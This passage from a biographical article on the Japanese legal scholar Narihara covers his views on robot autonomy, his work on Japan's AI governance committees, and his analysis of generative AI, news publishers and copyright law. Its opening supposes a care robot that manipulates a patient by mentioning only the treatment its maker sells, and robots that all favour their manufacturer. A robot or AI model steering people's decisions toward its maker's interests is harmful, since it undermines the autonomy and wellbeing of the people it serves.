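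Narihara observes that a robot can support a person's autonomy by helping them make a decision and carry it out, or undermine it by controlling and manipulating how they decide. A care robot might remind a patient of the available treatments, for example, or mention only the one its maker sells. Both tasks may require the same degree of technical autonomy, so a lawyer cannot tell from the robot's independence whether the patient is better off.

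Narihara concludes that machine autonomy is valuable only as a means of serving people's autonomy. He limits this conclusion to current technology, which leaves room for a different answer later. In his 2017 outline on AI network law, he had likewise thought that lawyers might one day need to discuss rights and duties for AI.

He then considers robots as a group, as he had in his earlier work on AI networking. As robots connect to one another, he expects the law to need a system of checks and balances among them. Autonomy would then mean that the robots regulate themselves as a group, and each robot's independence would matter less. The proposal borrows from constitutional design, where branches of government restrain one another because they have different powers and answer to different people. Robots from one manufacturer, running the same software, might all make the same mistake or all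 favour the manufacturer. The checks would work only if the robots differed in relevant ways, and someone would have to require those differences.

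## Government advice, generative AI and his present post, 2023 to 2026

Narihara spent August 2023 to May 2024 as a visiting scholar at the Harvard-Yenching Institute, which brings scholars from Asian universities to Harvard. Its profile of him gives his subject as a comparative study of "the integrated governance of real and virtual worlds", which follows on from his 2022 article on the metaverse. According to his University of Vienna CV, the Telecommunication Advancement Foundation awarded him a grant in September 2022 for long-term research abroad. The grant probably paid for some of the stay.

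The same CV lists him as a guest professor at the University of Vienna's Department of Innovation and Digitalisation in Law, without dates. He seems to have held the title at some point in 2024, because the CV includes a prize he received that February and lists as forthcoming a chapter published that December.

### Ministry committees and briefings

Narihara belongs to two of the communications ministry's expert bodies. The first is the AI Governance Study Group, which mainly revises the AI Guidelines for Business. He was a member by 27 April 2022 (the ministry's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議（第 21回）ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第 17回）合同会議 議事概要*, 2022) and was still listed on 1 November 2025. The group's chair is Susumu Hirano, who led the drafting of the 2017 guidelines while Narihara was an official, and its deputy chair is Takehiro Ohya. Eleven of the 32 members work for companies, including Google, Microsoft and Fujitsu.

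At the April 2022 meeting the lawyer Hiroyuki Sanbe, another member, reported on AI regulation in the United States. Narihara noted that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, had said that selling or using a racially biased algorithm might break its existing statute. He asked how likely the FTC was to act on that view, and whether companies were regulating themselves in anticipation. Sanbe mentioned a Californian face-recognition company that the FTC had told to delete data and algorithms. The minutes do not describe that case as one about discrimination, so it only partly answered Narihara's first question. On the second, Sanbe said self-regulation was clearly advancing, though companies were also thinking of state privacy laws.

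The ministry's *AI ネットワーク社会推進会議（第 30 回） AI ガバナンス検討会（第 26 回）合同会議 議事概要* (2025) records Narihara's comments on the draft of version 1.1 of the guidelines at a joint meeting on 7 March 2025. The draft listed biased output as a technical risk of AI and discrimination in triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, as a social risk. Narihara accepted that discrimination belonged in both categories, because what counts as discrimination depends largely on social context. But he found triage too narrow an example and asked for wording that would cover AI used to select people in medicine, education and similar settings.

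He also asked the ministry to separate the risks that a business can deal with from those that affect society as a whole. A company can check its hiring software for bias, for instance, but can do little about unemployment across the economy or damage to democracy. Without this distinction, guidelines for companies may list harms that no company can prevent. An official replied that the ministry would keep looking at whether it could divide the risks between business and government.

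The ministry's minutes for December 2025, February 2026 and March 2026 list him as present but record no remarks by him. In those months the group prepared version 1.2 of the guidelines, which added AI agents and "physical AI" such as robots. It also heard that 81% of the businesses in a ministry survey knew of the guidelines and 46% used them. Toshiya Jitsuzumi, another member, warned against reading much into these figures, since the survey had gone mainly to the companies the guidelines were written for.

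The second body is the ministry's Study Group on Information and Communications Law (情報通信法学研究会), which has sections for communications law, media law and AI. Narihara belonged to two of these sections in April 2025 and to all three by July 2026, as did many other members.

He has also spoken to ministry panels as an outside expert. The ministry's *プラットフォームサービスに関する研究会（第10回）* (2019) lists him as a guest speaker at a panel on platform services on 27 June 2019. He spoke about the American response to fake news, which his slides define as information that someone publishes to deceive, knowing it is false. He warned the panel not to overestimate the internet's role in fake news. Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow had estimated that the average American adult saw between one and a few fake stories during the 2016 election campaign, probably too few to decide the result. Yochai Benkler and colleagues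 blamed the spread of propaganda mainly on some thirty years of polarisation in American politics and media, and less on algorithms, targeted advertising and foreign interference.

Narihara drew seven lessons for Japan:

1. The government should say which harm it wants to prevent, since a lie about a candidate and a rumour during a disaster are different problems.
2. It should study how fake news actually affects Japanese elections before choosing measures.
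3. The measures should take in broadcasting as well as the internet.
4. Platforms, speakers, users and advertisers should share the responsibility.
5. Japan should use the law it already has, such as its rules on defamation and election offences.
6. It should support fact-checking and help people find varied, reliable reporting.
7. It should protect personal data, which makes false stories harder to target.

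The fifth lesson is that Japan has less need of new legislation than the United States because Japanese law gives speakers and platforms less protection. American courts protect a good deal of false speech about public figures, and platforms have Section 230 immunity.

On 18 March 2024, during his Harvard stay, he briefed a working group on the health of online information. The minutes again list him apart from the members. This time he discussed American regulation of content moderation, meaning platforms' decisions to remove, restrict, rank or label what users post. In his slides, he explained that the Constitution and Section 230 had kept the government's role small, so platforms moderated mostly under their own policies. Some states had recently passed laws on how platforms moderate, and courts were hearing challenges to them.

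### Advice to newsrooms

Narihara gave a talk on generative AI and journalism to the law study group's media section on 28 October 2024. News organisations were already using AI to analyse data, draft and proofread articles, translate, and answer readers' questions. In his slides, he also cites investigative work that uses AI to examine public documents, company accounts or satellite images, and the 2024 Pulitzer Prizes, which included reporting done with AI.

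Because AI systems sometimes produce false or biased statements, he advises reporters, editors and fact-checkers to check what a system produces and correct it where necessary. He also says news organisations should tell readers how they use AI and write rules for their own staff. Because many are short of money, he suggests they work out which tasks AI can do more cheaply and which benefit from a human journalist. He leaves open how far a publisher is liable if an article written with AI defames somebody.

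Checking takes time, which reduces the savings. But Narihara also thinks reliability is what news organisations sell. If fabricated images and false answers become common, readers may put more value on a newsroom that can tell them what is genuine.

### Why AI companies and publishers need each other

He developed the rest of the talk into a long article, *生成 AI とメディアのエコシステム構築に向けた法的課題* (2025), in the ministry's journal. The article discusses the legal problems of building an "ecosystem" in which generative AI and the media can both survive.

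AI services compete most strongly with newspapers when they use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The service searches outside sources such as news sites and passes what it finds to a language model, which writes an answer. A reader satisfied with the answer has no reason to open the article, so the newspaper loses the visit. Japan's newspaper association complains that such services now give away the content of articles instead of directing people to them.

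Yet AI services depend on journalism. Language models learn from large amounts of text that often include it, and RAG can't answer questions about today's events unless somebody has reported them. If AI services take away the income that pays for reporting, they reduce their own supply of news. Narihara therefore thinks AI developers should share some of their profits with publishers. Some already do. OpenAI has agreements with the Associated Press, Axel Springer, the *Financial Times* and others, and in March 2025 the Japanese news agency Kyodo agreed to supply Google's Gemini app with current news.

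### How to get publishers paid in Japan

Developers have little reason to sign such agreements under Japanese copyright law. Since a 2018 amendment, Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act has let anyone use a work without permission if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses. This covers data analysis and most AI training. The copyright scholar Tatsuhiro Ueno has called Japan a "machine learning paradise".

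Narihara does not want to repeal the exception, because developers would face enormous costs if they had to ask every copyright owner for permission. He also doubts that a compulsory levy would work. A levy is hard to justify in theory, because Article 30-4 assumes that this kind of use does not normally harm copyright owners. Collecting the money and distributing it fairly would also be expensive, and each publisher or author would probably receive little.

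The remaining option is a contract. Narihara argues that developers have a reason to pay for material the law otherwise lets them take, because the proviso to Article 30-4 withdraws the exception where a use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. The government's copyright advisers have long held that the proviso covers copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. In March 2024 they added that the exception may also be unavailable when a newspaper sells access to its articles in a form ready for analysis and a developer instead copies a substantial body of the same articles from the newspaper's public website. On this reading, a newspaper that builds a product for AI developers also strengthens its legal position against developers who don't buy it.

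The approach favours large publishers, since a local paper or a freelance writer may not be able to build and sell a database. Many sites also use technical measures to block programs that collect training data. The government's advisers said such measures might, in some cases, suggest that the owner plans to sell a database later. Narihara thinks they are only one piece of evidence under present law, but he considers it worth discussing a further-reaching amendment, under which anyone who gets round the measures to copy a work would lose the benefit of Article 30-4. This would make the law clearer for both sides. In the terms of his earlier work, the law would back a restriction that the publisher had built into its architecture.

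Copyright does not protect facts, so an AI service that reports an article's facts in different words generally doesn't infringe, and publishers would have to rely on contracts, technical barriers or tort law. RAG carries more copyright risk than training. If a service copies articles to reproduce some of their wording in its answers, the exception in Article 30-4 does not apply. Another exception, Article 47-5, covers only minor uses that are incidental to providing search or analysis results, and Narihara expects that generated answers will seldom count as incidental.

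In August 2025 the *Yomiuri* newspaper sued the AI search company Perplexity over its use of articles. The *Asahi* and *Nikkei* sued the same month, and also claim that Perplexity engaged in unfair competition by attaching their names to false answers. Narihara notes that this claim makes the dispute relevant to misinformation as well as copyright.

Narihara also draws on competition law. Japan's Fair Trade Commission said in 2023 that a search company might abuse a superior bargaining position if it forced very low fees, or none, on news publishers. Narihara thinks the same could hold for a powerful AI developer. However, the argument applies only where the publisher has a right to refuse, for instance under the proviso to Article 30-4, because the developer owes no licence fee if Article 30-4 lets it use the news articles without permission.

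### What he takes from American and European law

In the United States the outcome depends on "fair use", for which courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was used, and the effect on the work's market. The result is hard to predict, and Narihara considers the clarity of Article 30-4 an advantage. But he thinks uncertainty is one reason American developers sign licensing contracts, because doing so is safer than risking a lawsuit. His article examines three rulings from 2025.

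In February a court in Delaware ruled against Ross, which had used summaries from Thomson Reuters' legal database to train a legal search engine. The court found that Ross had not used the material in a sufficiently new way, and that this use was harming both the market for legal research and a potential market for training data. Narihara advises against applying the ruling directly to generative AI, because Ross's product only searched for existing text and the two companies were close competitors.

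In June a Californian court held that Anthropic made fair use of books when it trained its Claude models on them and when it scanned books it had bought, but not when it built a library from pirated copies. Narihara stresses that the court assumed Claude's output did not reproduce the authors' books. He thinks that, on those facts, Japanese law might also permit the training. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims over the pirated copies.

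Two days after the Anthropic ruling, another judge of the same court found for Meta, but mainly because the authors had not proved their case. The judge thought a model could harm authors without copying a sentence, by flooding the market with competing works. He called this "dilution" and suggested that news may be especially vulnerable to it. Narihara reads the ruling as a warning to developers despite Meta's win, and he asks whether dilution could also trigger the proviso to Article 30-4.

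He disagrees with both Californian rulings on one point, their refusal to count the licence fees that authors lost when a company trained on their books without paying. The judges probably feared circular reasoning. Any unpaid use costs the owner a possible fee, so if courts counted the fee as harm, that factor would always favour the owner. Narihara replies that a court can determine as a matter of fact whether a licensing market exists for a given kind of work and whether developers can use it.

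The reply is persuasive for news, since publishers can point to signed agreements, but the argument is still partly circular. By Narihara's own account, developers sign partly because they fear losing in court, so the agreements can't be wholly independent evidence of what the law should be.

American competition law has so far helped publishers less. After a court found that Google had broken antitrust law, the Justice Department asked the court to require Google to let publishers keep their content out of individual Google products. The court declined in September 2025.

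The main idea Narihara takes from the European Union is disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which would help publishers find out whom to ask for payment. Many leading developers have also signed a July 2025 code of practice, under which they should respect websites' machine-readable instructions to stay out and prevent their models from reproducing protected works. These rules may change, since the EU proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025.

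Japan has since moved towards disclosure too. The government drafted a "principle code" on generative AI, intellectual property and transparency, under which companies would follow each principle or explain why they do not. In January 2026 the Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, objected that the draft left unclear what would count as an adequate explanation. It also asked which article of Japan's 2025 AI law the code was based on.

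The newspaper association had argued that companies should not offer AI services so unfinished that they spread errors. Narihara answers that the quality of what people produce is not a matter for copyright law, so its exceptions are the wrong place to deal with errors. If Japan needs stronger rules against misinformation, he argues, parliament should consider making them, with due regard for free expression.

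For now, he suggests that the government set out its policy in the AI Guidelines for Business and ask developers to cooperate. Article 7 of the AI law gives businesses a duty to cooperate with government measures, but no specific duty to prevent misinformation. At the March 2026 meeting, Hirano pointed out that the article says businesses "must" cooperate, while citizens need only try. The government nevertheless describes the businesses' duty as a duty to make an effort, according to the ministry's minutes. It is therefore still uncertain how much pressure the government can exert through the guidelines.

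### Present post and projects

Narihara was still an associate professor at Kyushu University in July 2026, according to the law study group's latest list. In March 2025 he gave an online seminar for the law school's continuing education office on the future of Japan's personal information law, which the government was reviewing.

NII's grant database lists him on three joint projects that run into the 2026 fiscal year or beyond. The first, led by Kazuhiro Tsuchida of Waseda University (2024–2027), is the closest in subject to the 2025 article. It compares ways of regulating digital technology, including competition law, AI regulation, rules that apply before any harm occurs, and "co-regulation", in which government and industry share the task. The second, led by Narufumi Kadomatsu of Kobe University (2023–2027), reconsiders the theory of property in light of sharing, licensing and commons.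 The third, led by Hiroaki Murakami of Seijo University (2023–2026), studies personal data protection across national borders.
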